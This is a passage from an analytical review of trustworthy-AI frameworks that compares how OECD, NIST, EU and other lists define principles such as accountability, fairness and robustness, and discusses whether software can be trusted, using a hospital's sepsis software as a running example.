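| Transparency and explanation | One item | One item | One item, and half of another | One item | Merged with fairness and accountability |
| Accountability | One item | One item | Merged with transparency | One item | Merged with fairness and transparency |
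| Fairness | One item | Part of human rights | One item | One item | Merged with accountability and transparency |
| Privacy | One item | Part of human rights | One item | One item | One item |
| Human oversight | One item | Part of human rights | None | One item | Part of human-centricity |
| Environment | One item, with society | Part of inclusive growth | None | One item | None |
| Education | None | None, but advice to governments | None | One item | One item |
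| Growth or innovation | None | One item | None | None | Two items |

All five lists include safety or security, transparency, accountability, fairness and privacy in some form. Only NIST's has a separate item for whether the system works, which is probably the first thing a hospital would ask about sepsis software. The European group puts accuracy under robustness, and the OECD's principles require systems to "function appropriately" without mentioning accuracy. NIST has no item for human oversight, but it mentions people's ability to intervene in a system or shut it down as one of several means to safety.

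The merging also makes the principles hard to count. The OECD's five principles cover most of what UNESCO divides into ten. Human oversight has its own heading on two of the five lists but appears in some form in the text of all five.

### Ten counts and their methods

Since at least 2018, researchers have reviewed AI ethics guidelines to count the principles they share. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* compares ten of these reviews. In the best known, from 2019, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena searched for non-binding ethical guidelines from organisations and found 84, after removing duplicates. They sorted the contents into eleven principles and saw a convergence on five: transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. Even transparency, the most common, appeared in only 73 of the 84 documents, and privacy appeared in 47.

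Fjeld and colleagues (2020) chose 36 prominent documents, found 47 principles in them, and grouped these into eight themes. Five of the themes resemble Jobin's: accountability, privacy, fairness and non-discrimination, safety and security, and transparency and explainability. The other three are human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Corrêa and colleagues (2023) had the largest sample, 200 documents, and identified 17 principles. Their top five were similar to those of both earlier studies. Hagendorff (2020) found accountability, fairness and privacy in about 80% of 22 guidelines.

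The results depend partly on how each team chose its categories. Attard-Frost and colleagues searched 47 guidelines for four principles chosen in advance (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency), so their study could not show that another principle was more common. Zeng and colleagues searched 27 proposals for keywords they had picked by hand. Laine and colleagues, who studied research on AI auditing, grouped 54 terms into eight principles. They then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity for completeness, although none of their 93 articles explicitly mentioned them. Readers could easily mistake the appearance of "sustainability" in that study's results for a finding.

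*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), the most recent of these tallies, draws on ten earlier reviews rather than new documents. It matches the most frequent principles in those reviews to the seven European requirements, and every requirement has a counterpart. Professional responsibility also scored highly but has no separate place on the European list.

This match is much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations would be. The ten reviews cover 612 documents and articles between them, but the prominent ones are probably in several reviews, and any review since 2019 could have included the European guidelines themselves. The reviews also give every document the same weight, so a company's one-page statement counts for as much as a text that governments negotiated for years.

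### What governments write about and what researchers study

Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024), in *Trust Issues*, examined whether governments and researchers concentrate on the same aspects of trustworthiness. For the government side, they read ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and marked every term related to trustworthiness. Six terms came up consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

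They used a classifier to pick out about 2.3 million AI publications from 2010 to 2021, then searched the titles and abstracts for terms taken mostly from NIST's framework. They found at least one of the terms in 322,209 publications. For each of 13 terms, they then read the 50 most cited papers of 2021, 650 in all, to see what the writers meant by it.

Accountability was among the most frequent terms in the policy documents and the rarest in the research. In 2021, 276 publications mentioned it, while 14,812 mentioned reliability. Transparency, fairness and explainability were also among the five rarest terms in the research, though all three are common in government policy.

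Part of this gap arises because the words have other meanings. "Reliable" is ordinary praise in engineering, and many abstracts used it only to describe a new method's results. About a third of the reliability papers used AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. "Bias" was even more misleading, because in nearly two thirds of the abstracts it meant a technical feature of learning algorithms. Only the remaining third dealt with racial or gender bias or with ways of addressing it. Some accountability research is also probably published in law and public administration, where a search for AI papers would miss it.

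Even so, a fifty-fold difference is hard to explain by vocabulary alone. Accountability concerns who answers for a system, which a computer scientist cannot score on a test set. A hospital could draw on thousands of papers to measure how reliable its sepsis software is, but it would find much less in the technical literature about who should answer for a missed case.

### The same word in different frameworks

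Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that governments broadly agree on what the terms mean and that the differences could be overcome. Their evidence supports this conclusion for the topics governments care about, but much less for what anyone is required to do.

A researcher counting principles would record "explainability" for Britain, Canada and Japan, but their policies call for different things. The five countries wrote mostly for government agencies and businesses, but suppose a hospital followed their policies and a patient asked why it had ordered her blood test. Under the British guidance, she should be able to discuss the decision with a competent person, and the hospital should have prepared explanations that children and other vulnerable people can follow. Canada's policy would also have the hospital explain the data used to train the system, and its requirements increase with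 how serious and lasting the system's effects are. Japan's policy calls for explanations "case by case", and Japan is the only one of the five that doesn't expect affected people to receive one as a rule.

The meaning of fairness varies at least as much. Japan's text rules out unjustified discrimination and lists the grounds, such as race, gender, nationality and age. Canada's relies on an older legal idea of fair procedure, which requires an impartial decision-maker, no undue delay, a chance to be heard and a right to be told the reasons. It does not discuss discrimination in this context. Software that detected sepsis equally well in every group would do well under Japan's text, but could still be unfair under Canada's if patients had no way to respond to its conclusions about them.

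All five governments want someone to be accountable, but only two describe how to assign that responsibility when a government agency uses AI. Canada assigns it to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone that official names. The United Kingdom makes data protection officers directly responsible for managing data risks. Australia's policy instead includes possible compensation for people an AI system has harmed.

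The international frameworks also put the same requirement under different principles. One example is traceability, which means keeping a record of the data and decisions behind an output, such as a hospital's log of every sepsis score and the data used to calculate it. The European group puts traceability under transparency. The OECD put it under robustness in 2019 and moved it to accountability in 2024.

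Unlike most other writers, NIST also distinguishes transparency ("what happened" in a system) from explainability ("how" it reached a decision) and interpretability ("why", meaning what the output signifies for the user). For a sepsis warning, these might be the record that the score reached 72 at 03:40, a description of how the software combines heart rate with laboratory results, and a note that this patient's score rose mainly because of falling blood pressure. The European group covers all three with one requirement, which also extends to the developer's business model. Amazon's definitions of explainability and interpretability are nearly the reverse of NIST's, according to Toney-Wails and colleagues. If a supplier and a hospital used different definitions, the supplier could promise "interpretable" software in good faith and deliver something the hospital had not asked for.

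One response is to match the concepts in one framework to those in another. *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks* (Pileggi, 2026) does this for the European guidelines and Australia's eight AI ethics principles. It presents an ontology, a map of concepts and their relations that a computer can search. The ontology treats fairness and accountability as equivalent across the two documents, although accountability is a principle in one and a requirement in the other.

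Such a map makes it easier to find what each framework has on a subject, but Pileggi warns that partial matches can introduce inaccuracies. The Canadian and Japanese ideas of fairness would be one such match. The ontology covers only two frameworks so far, and nobody outside the project has validated it.

The frameworks therefore agree on principles but less on requirements. Their agreement could still be useful, because governments that agree that someone must be accountable can at least argue about who, and a company that sells to several countries knows which subjects to prepare for. But a manufacturer could not assume that documents that satisfied one government would satisfy the next.

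### How independent the lists are

Agreement among the frameworks is weaker evidence than the counts suggest, because their writers have borrowed freely from one another. If five hospitals separately tested the same sepsis system and all found it accurate, their agreement would be strong evidence, but if four had copied the fifth's report, it would be no stronger than one test.

The OECD is the most common source. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a set drawn from them. A review that includes both documents counts much the same text twice. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) adapts its definition of an AI system from the OECD and an ISO standard, and takes its definition of "AI actors" from the OECD. Its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety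 come from ISO documents. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which Kowald and colleagues quote, repeats the OECD's revised definition almost word for word.

National lists also draw on earlier documents. Australia based its principles on IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, according to Pileggi. Toney-Wails and colleagues chose five countries that had all signed up to the OECD's recommendation, so their policies were likely to resemble each other.

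Authors also carry ideas from one document to another. In 2018, Floridi and colleagues derived four principles from earlier documents and added a fifth, "explicability". They used this word, which is rare in ordinary English, to cover both the intelligibility of a system and accountability for it. Luciano Floridi was also a member of the European expert group, which made explicability one of its four principles the following year. Kowald and colleagues later wrote that frameworks agree on four fundamental principles, but the four they name are the European group's, and one of the works they cite to support this claim is an article about the European guidelines.

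Frameworks that borrow from one another still agree. A government that adopts the OECD's text has accepted it, and common definitions save companies a lot of work. NIST and the OECD both set out to align their work with that of other bodies, so convergence was partly the aim. But borrowing weakens the argument that the common items must be the right ones because so many groups arrived at them. If the first few committees overlooked something, most of the later ones probably did too. Accuracy may be an example, since few frameworks list it as a separate item.

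### Dimensions that only some lists include

The frameworks disagree most clearly about whether to list environmental well-being. The European group combined it with societal well-being in one requirement, and UNESCO made sustainability a principle. The OECD included protection of natural environments in 2019 and explicitly added environmental sustainability in 2024. NIST doesn't list it as a characteristic, although its definition of safety covers danger to the environment as well as to life, health and property. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of the 84 documents they reviewed.

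Researchers often drop environmental well-being when they combine the lists. Kowald and colleagues reduced the literature to six requirements and described environmental well-being, data governance, safety and a few others as "overarching aspects" that underpin the six. They strongly recommend committing to all of these aspects, but they give definitions, methods and open problems only for the six requirements. A developer using their paper as a guide would therefore get no practical help with environmental effects.

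There is a reasonable case for leaving the environment out. If trust is the expectation that a system will help someone achieve their goals, running the sepsis software on coal power has no bearing on whether the nurse should trust its warnings. The case for including the environment is that the software also affects the hospital's patients and neighbours, who may want to know more than whether it works.

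Economic growth, innovation and fair competition, which appear on the OECD's and Japan's lists, also give a nurse no reason to act on an AI system's warning. Many frameworks thus mix reasons to rely on a particular system with hopes for what AI will do for society. This does little harm while everyone shares those hopes, but it makes the definition of a trustworthy system depend on political questions on which governments change their minds.

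### The revision of the US framework

The OECD and the United States, one of its members, have recently moved in opposite directions on some of these questions. In May 2024, governments revised the OECD's recommendation with generative AI in mind. They added references to environmental sustainability and to the need to address misinformation and disinformation while respecting freedom of expression. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that misbehaves.

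On 23 July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that told NIST to revise its framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to a notice on the framework's online edition. Two of these subjects, misinformation and climate change, are close to what the OECD had added fourteen months earlier.

The instruction would change little in the chapter on the seven characteristics, which mentions neither misinformation nor climate change. The chapter's account of fairness is more likely to change, because NIST writes there that fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity". The framework's later part on governance also has a category on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. NIST could delete such phrases and still ask developers to manage harmful bias, or it could rewrite the fairness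 characteristic entirely. A full rewrite would matter far more to a hospital, since it could affect whether a supplier tests how well the software detects sepsis in different groups of patients.

NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revision among the resources it still had to produce to advance the administration's priorities. The project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes version 1.0 as "being revised". The page also announces related work done in the meantime, including an April 2026 concept note on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

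The technology's official name changed before the framework did. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the new term applies to the federal government's official documents and communications. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything. Federal usage may now extend the term to software that computes a sepsis score from a patient's pulse and blood results.

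NIST began to comply the next day. Its Information Technology Laboratory's web page now describes an "SI Program" whose first area of work is testing for "Trustworthy SI", though another heading on the page still reads "Using AI to Enhance Productivity". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an older topic page with a new title, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" in its menu. NIST was using the new term in technical work by 9 November, when it invited comments on a draft report about attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" (NIST, 2026).

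Because of the name change, researchers who repeat the counting studies will miss recent US documents if they search only for "artificial intelligence", and people who compare the US framework with others will have to translate one more term. The seven characteristics have stayed the same so far, but a later version may define fairness differently, so a hospital that requires its supplier to follow the US framework would be wise to specify version 1.0 in the contract.

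## Whether a machine can be trusted, and what the frameworks mean by trust

Trustworthy AI frameworks are based on the assumption that an AI system can deserve trust. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European expert group, disagreed. In 2019 he called the idea behind the group's guidelines "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

A dishonest colleague is untrustworthy, but on Metzinger's view a sepsis system is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as a number has no colour. Philosophers call it a category mistake to apply a term to the wrong kind of thing in this way. The objection therefore applies however well an AI system performs. It matters because the AI Act builds on those guidelines, and because people who call software trustworthy may expect things of it that only a person can provide.

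### Reliance, goodwill and betrayal

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reject the objection but set it out clearly:

1. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps to moral obligations, towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

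The first premise draws heavily on the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that people who trust someone count on that person's goodwill. In 1996 Karen Jones added that they expect the person to be "directly and favourably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on them. A friend meets this expectation if she keeps a secret because its owner depends on her, rather than only to stay out of trouble.

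Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, develops the argument by asking how people react when things go wrong. People are disappointed when their computer will not start or their dog tears up the couch, but they may feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. Ryan takes betrayal as a sign that there was trust, and disappointment as a sign of mere reliance.

People can also rely on someone without trusting them. Ryan borrows an example from Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears the law. Staff who know this may find him reliable, but they don't trust him. He could therefore disappoint them but not betray them.

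Ryan considers three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do something, whatever their motive. The affective account adds goodwill, and the normative account adds an obligation that the trusted party can be blamed for breaking. Software can satisfy the rational account, since a nurse can be confident in a sepsis system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But Ryan argues that this account describes reliance rather than trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* likewise concludes that people can rely on medical AI systems but cannot trust them.

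Part of this dispute is about definitions. The philosophers use "reliance" for acting on the supposition that something will do what one expects, which includes much of what Lee and See mean by "trust". Lee and See's definition doesn't require goodwill, so under it, trusting a machine is not a category mistake.

Ryan's practical worries do not depend on how we define trust. Calling software trustworthy may encourage people to think it cares about them. It may also help companies avoid blame. If the sepsis system misses a case, the manufacturer would probably prefer staff to blame the software rather than the company for releasing it.

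### Whether the premises hold

The second premise is easy to accept for software that computes a risk score. Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks), and Zanotti and colleagues also set aside what future systems might be like. Current language models make the premise harder to apply. If a nurse tells a model that a patient's life depends on its answer, the answer may well change. Ryan would reply that the model only imitates concern and that nothing matters to it. That may be right, but the nurse cannot check a claim about the model's inner life by reading its answers.

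The first premise faces more objections. People often say they trust a hospital, and a hospital is not a person. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, argue that people who say this mean more than that the hospital is reliable. A patient might find that a hospital's procedures are complete and up to date, and still not trust it because the staff don't seem to care about patients or may not follow the procedures. This is a good reason to reject Metzinger's claim that only humans can be trustworthy. It is a much weaker reason to think that software can be, because the patient's doubts are about the staff.

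Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani tried to close this gap in 2011 by arguing that people can trust a whole network of humans, organisations and software, such as the auction site eBay. Ryan responds with one of their own examples, in which a passenger who gets poor service may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. By the same reasoning, people can trust eBay without trusting each of its parts, so trust in the network doesn't show that anyone trusts the software.

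Ryan therefore recommends trusting the companies and people behind AI and relying on the technology. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly describes trust in AI as relying on the system to act as expected and trusting its developers not to exploit that confidence. In the hospital example, the nurse would rely on the software to flag sepsis and trust the manufacturer to report its failures. If the manufacturer knew the software missed many cases and said nothing, the nurse could reasonably feel betrayed.

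This arrangement works only if somebody can be held responsible for what the software does. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a system learns and acts on its own, nobody may have enough control over it to deserve the blame. Ryan replies that a company that puts a product on the market is responsible for its safety, however independently it behaves, and adds that makers of self-driving cars already accept this responsibility. Ryan's argument is stronger, because a manufacturer may be unable to predict each score its software will produce, but it can decide how much to test the software and when to withdraw it.

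### Definitions of trust made for machines

Other writers have looked for a definition of trust that applies directly to machines. According to Zanotti and colleagues, Andrea Ferrario and co-authors hold that a doctor trusts a medical AI system when they are willing to rely on it without seeking more information about its abilities. The doctor checks its performance at first, and begins to trust it when they stop checking. This definition does not require goodwill. However, automation researchers also call it complacency when people stop checking, so a hospital that wanted more trust in this sense might be asking its staff to be less careful.

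Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a user trusts an AI system to keep to a contract, which may be explicit or implied. For example, the contract for the sepsis system might be that it flags at least 80% of cases among adults on general wards. The nurse could then trust it for that purpose only. This account is more precise than most talk of trustworthy AI, and it makes trust easier to justify because someone can test whether the system keeps to the contract. Ryan could still object that software makes no promises, and if the promise is the manufacturer's, the nurse is again trusting the manufacturer.

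Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets its own obligations, which come from its function. A heart is supposed to pump blood even though it has no motives, and sepsis software is likewise supposed to detect sepsis. But a function can be bad for the people it affects. If a hospital bought software to get patients out of expensive beds as early as possible, the software could fulfil that function perfectly, and the patients would still have little reason to trust it.

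Zanotti and colleagues instead ask what the term "trustworthy AI" is for. Their example is systems that detect skin cancer about as well as doctors in tests, although some of these systems have performed much worse on dark skin. They also ask who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis when nobody can reconstruct how the system reached it. They think "reliable" is too narrow because people need a word that covers these matters as well as accuracy.

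They therefore separate trust in people from trust in AI but argue that the two have a common core. In both cases, the person who trusts is vulnerable and needs the other party to be reliable, but reliability is not enough. The extra element may be goodwill or a sense of obligation when we trust people, and is things like fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy when we trust AI systems. They add that one could also treat "trustworthy AI" as a metaphor, literally false but still useful.

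This is probably the best defence of the term, although the skin cancer example is weaker than it looks. A system that works badly on dark skin is unreliable for those patients, so Ryan's preferred term, "reliable AI", would cover that failure. Ryan's term would not cover a system that worked equally well for everyone but gave patients no way to challenge its conclusions. The proposal is also a choice about vocabulary, as Zanotti and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say one could use a completely different word for AI.

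Engineers had been calling machines trustworthy for years. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021) traces this usage in computing to a 2002 email from Bill Gates to Microsoft's employees, in which "trustworthy" meant available, reliable and secure. The paper also cites an international standard that defines trustworthiness as an item's ability "to perform as and when required". A machine can be trustworthy in this sense without caring about the people who use it. Problems arise when the frameworks also draw on a definition that was written for people.

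### What the European expert group meant

The European expert group defined trust in the glossary of its guidelines, taking the definition from a 2018 article by Keng Siau and Weiyu Wang on building trust in AI. In this definition, trust may be a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability; a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation; or a combination of the two.

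This definition doesn't settle whether trust is an attitude, as in Lee and See's definition, or an intention, as in that of Mayer and colleagues. It also includes benevolence, which Ryan says a machine cannot have. The group partly recognised the problem, conceding that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines. It answered that people should be able to trust the system and also everyone and every process involved in it, from design to use. As Ryan points out, only the claim about the technology itself is controversial. Without that claim, the guidelines would still apply to developers and hospitals, and most of the requirements would stay the same.

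The European Commission received more than 500 comments on the draft the group published in December 2018. One of the most critical came from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, and Swiss researchers. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, their joint response, Loi asks what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether the word describes the AI system, the people behind it or both.

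In the final guidelines, it describes both. They also define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, so "trustworthy" is a heading for these three properties and adds nothing to them. A heading can be useful, as Zanotti and colleagues argue, but developers then learn what to aim for mostly from the other three words.

Loi also asks whether an algorithm remains the same system after its developers retrain it. If the sepsis software changed every month, a nurse's experience with the April version would be weaker evidence about the June version. Including people and processes in the definition helps, because the nurse could trust the manufacturer's method of testing each update even though the software kept changing.

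Another of Loi's points applies to nearly every framework. The guidelines emphasise transparency, but trust arguably means being willing to rely on someone without checking what they do. A nurse who wants to see the log behind every score does not yet trust the system. Loi concludes that transparency is still useful but plays only a supporting part, since few people will look closely at something they already trust.

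The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives a reason for wanting transparency anyway. According to Ho and Caals, she has argued that trust is worth discussing only together with trustworthiness, and that people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability to decide whom to trust. The people who use the system don't have to examine the evidence themselves. An inspector can go through the logs for the nurse, but the nurse then needs a reason to trust the inspector.

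### A formula for a doctor's trust

NIST studied trust more directly than the European group did. Stanton, who worked at NIST, and Jensen, then at the University of Connecticut, wrote a draft report for it that expresses a user's trust in an AI system as a number between 0 and 1:

**Trust = user trust potential × user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness**

User trust potential is how readily this person trusts AI in general, which may depend on such things as personality, age, culture and experience. User experience is how easy and satisfying the system is to use. Perceived technical trustworthiness is the user's judgement of nine characteristics, including accuracy, safety and privacy. For each characteristic, the calculation has three steps:

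1. The user rates its importance from 1 to 10. Dividing by the total of all nine ratings gives its share of importance.
2. Someone measures how well the system does on it, as a percentage. Dividing this by the risk of the situation, from 1 to 10, gives its "sufficiency".
3. Multiplying the share by the sufficiency gives its contribution, and the nine contributions add up to perceived technical trustworthiness.

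Stanton and Jensen give the example of a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care, where the risk is 10. They do the calculation only for accuracy, but they give enough figures to do the rest. The nine importance ratings add up to 65.

| Characteristic | Importance (1–10) | Measured value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 0.012 |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 0.013 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 0.012 |
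| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 0.005 |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 0.005 |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 0.012 |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 0.013 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 0.002 |
| Total | 65 | | 0.074 |

Accuracy, for example, has a share of 9/65, or about 0.138, and a sufficiency of 0.90/10, or 0.09. Their product is about 0.012. (The draft gives the share as 0.12, an arithmetic error.) If the doctor's trust potential were 0.8 and the user experience 0.9, overall trust would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.074, or about 0.05.

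That result is strange for a system that does well on most of what the doctor cares about. It is low because the calculation divides by risk, so when the risk is 10, even a system that scored 100% on every characteristic would get only 0.1. The draft's other example is an app that picks songs for a student, with a risk of 2. The app scores 0% on privacy, objectivity and accountability and 5% on safety, but the same calculation gives it 0.29, nearly four times the figure in the doctor's example.

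Mayer and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping trust separate from risk and comparing the two. Stanton and Jensen describe that distinction earlier in their draft, but their formula makes risk part of perceived trustworthiness. The formula therefore cannot represent a doctor who trusts a system highly but thinks a particular decision is too dangerous to leave to it.

Adding the contributions also lets strengths hide a serious weakness. The doctor gave accountability the highest importance rating, and the system scored zero on it. Raising that score to 100% would increase the total only from 0.074 to 0.089. NIST's later framework is more sensible on this point because it describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics.

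Stanton and Jensen offered the formula as an illustration and left open how to measure importance, sufficiency and risk. NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023, the same month it published its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST gave no reason in the withdrawal notice. The NIST project behind the draft has contributed to newer research on measuring users' trust.

### How the dimensions match the research on trust

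The items on the frameworks' lists resemble the three bases of trust that Lee and See describe, but the match is uneven.

| Basis of trust | Dimensions that provide this information | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: what the system does | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, safety, security | Closely. Test results show how well the system works. |
| Process: how it works | Transparency, explainability, data governance | Fairly well, if the user can understand the information. |
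| Purpose: why its makers built it | Accountability, fairness, human autonomy, well-being | Loosely. These concern the makers' duties more than their motives. |

Accountability matches purpose only loosely. A manufacturer that must answer for missed cases has a reason to prevent them, but it is the same kind of reason that Potter's employer has for behaving well, which is fear of the law. The nurse may not mind, since a missed case does the same harm whatever the manufacturer's motives were. But a philosopher who shares Ryan's view would say that accountability makes the manufacturer more reliable without making it more trustworthy.

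Privacy and environmental well-being do not fit any of the bases well, because Lee and See were writing about operators and these two mainly protect other people, such as the patient whose record the sepsis software reads.

Some of the frameworks' writers cite research on trust. Stanton and Jensen cite Mayer and colleagues, Muir, Lee and See, and Hoff and Bashir, and explain what they take from each. In its glossary, the European group cites Siau and Wang for its definition of trust. Three of the four beliefs in that definition (competence, benevolence and integrity) closely resemble the qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model, which the glossary doesn't cite.

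The dimensions resemble the bases of trust, but the lists grew mostly out of ethical principles and engineering standards. Research on trust influenced how some writers defined the word, but had much less visible influence on what they listed. They may have arrived at similar items simply because anyone who depends on a machine wants to know whether it works, how it works and who is behind it.

### More trust or better-placed trust

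The main idea missing from the frameworks is calibration, which means matching trust to the correct level and sometimes requires trusting a machine less. Most frameworks treat more trust as the goal and the public's lack of it as an obstacle. In a 2020 policy paper, the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". Stanton and Jensen hoped their research would help large parts of the population accept the technology. Their formula doesn't include a correct level of trust to compare with the user's, so it can't be used to identify when someone trusts a system too much.

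The frameworks generally aim to increase trust, but some provisions address overreliance. The European group's assessment list includes a question about whether developers have safeguards against it, and the AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can remain aware of automation bias. Both provisions treat overreliance as a problem for human oversight.

Making a system more trustworthy doesn't reliably increase trust in it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) reviews research on trust in AI in public services. In one study, an algorithm's transparency had little effect on how much people trusted its advice. In another, Japanese respondents were more likely to trust an AI-assisted care plan if they knew a human was still involved in the decision. Outside AI, the British government began publishing detailed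 annual reports on animal experiments to show that scientists were trustworthy, and this seems to have increased public mistrust.

This evidence is thin. Laux and colleagues began with 541 papers and found only nine empirical studies that met all their criteria, none of which had participants from the EU. But the finding about human involvement suggests a danger, which is that telling people a human is involved might raise their trust even if that person has no real influence. If success were judged by patients' trust, a hospital could succeed by telling them that a nurse reviews every sepsis score, even if the nurse had only three seconds for each.

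People may also have good reasons not to trust a system that passes every test. Laux and colleagues cite the philosopher Naomi Scheman, who argues that groups that have faced discrimination can rationally distrust institutions whose credentials satisfy everyone else. A patient from such a group may doubt the sepsis software because of how hospitals have treated people like her. A campaign to raise her trust would be inappropriate until the hospital could show her that the software works for patients like her.

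### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues' main objection is that the AI Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They based this objection on the Commission's 2021 proposal, which banned uses of AI with "unacceptable" risks and allowed high-risk systems if the remaining risk was "acceptable". To ensure that high-risk systems were trustworthy, the Commission proposed that each one be assessed against the Act's requirements before it went on sale. The Act as adopted keeps this basic structure.

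Whether a system's risk is acceptable is a separate question from whether the system can be trusted. An app that picks terrible songs poses an acceptable risk, but nobody should trust its recommendations. The Act would ban a government's system for scoring its citizens' social behaviour if it led to unjustified treatment, even if the system were as accurate as its makers claim. A risk can also be acceptable to one person but not to another. The manufacturer of the sepsis software may accept that it misses one case in five, because nurses will probably notice most of those patients. A nurse or patient on an understaffed ward might find that risk unacceptable.

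So it matters who decides what is acceptable. Laux and colleagues found that the proposal left this mostly to developers, many of whom could assess their own systems. Others would need an assessment by a "notified body", an outside organisation that checks products against the law. Developers pay these bodies and can choose among them, so a lenient one might attract more business. Sepsis software sold as a medical device would probably need an outside assessment, so the nurse would have to trust the assessor to be strict with a paying customer.

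Laux and colleagues also argue that a one-off assessment cannot establish trustworthiness, which depends on continued checks, communication and accountability. This is a stronger objection to the word "trustworthy" than to the Act itself, because the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. But a hospital that treated a system's certificate as permanent proof of trustworthiness would be making the mistake Laux and colleagues describe.

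Ho and Caals read the Act more favourably, though they were not replying to Laux and colleagues in particular. They see it as dividing the work of checking among developers, users and public authorities, with legal requirements serving as "proxies" for trustworthiness. On this reading, a manufacturer that meets the requirements gives people who cannot examine its software some reason to trust it, though not proof that it deserves trust. They accept that the usual proxies are inadequate for systems still in real-world testing, where they think trust has to come from closer cooperation between those involved.

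Their account explains how a nurse could reasonably trust software without understanding it, but it doesn't remove the worry about who judges the risk, because a proxy is only as reliable as the people who check it. The Act may also promise less than its critics suppose, since *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that it aims to promote trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust. The Act should therefore be judged less by whether the public comes to trust AI than by whether its requirements keep out systems that don't deserve trust. That depends on what the requirements demand in practice, starting with how well a system has to work.

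## Technical robustness and safety

Frameworks use half a dozen terms for how well a system has to work, including accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety, and group these terms differently. Kowald and colleagues, for example, pair robustness with accuracy, and security with privacy. A system can have one of these properties and lack another, so a manufacturer that demonstrates one has not demonstrated the rest.

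### Six properties

NIST takes most of its definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness that two international standards bodies published in 2022. Each row of the table describes an invented version of the sepsis software that lacks that row's property but has the other five, with one exception.

| Property | Definition | Sepsis software that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its results are close to the true values. | It flags only half of all cases on every ward, as its manufacturer says it will. Nurses use it only as a backup to their own checks. |
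| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. | Its scores are good, but it freezes for ten minutes most weeks. It then restarts itself, and a message tells nurses to check patients by hand. |
| Robustness | It keeps its level of performance in a variety of circumstances. | It works well for adults and badly for children, so it shows a notice instead of a score when the patient is a child. |
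| Resilience | It withstands unexpected events, or degrades safely and returns to normal. | It has never failed, but a power cut would erase its settings, and the hospital would need a week to restore them. |
| Security | It keeps out unauthorised users and protects its data and functions from them. | A former employee's password still opens the patient records, though not the settings. |
| Safety | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. | Its warnings are correct, but each one starts a drip automatically, even for dialysis patients whom the extra fluid could kill. |

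Resilience is the exception because NIST counts it as part of security. Under that definition, software that cannot recover from a power cut is not fully secure.

Some of these definitions depend on decisions left to someone else. Software that flags half of all cases is reliable only because nobody required more, and a hospital that required 80% would call it unreliable. Safety likewise applies "under defined conditions", which somebody has to define. NIST adds to the ISO definition of robustness that a system should limit harm to people in "an unexpected setting". The software that refuses to score children meets this added requirement, although it does not keep its level of performance.

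### Average and worst-case error

None of the lists gives a formula for robustness. The usual way to make it precise is to compare two kinds of error:

**Average error = E[ L(f(x), y) ]**

**Worst-case error = E[ max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ in S(x) ]**

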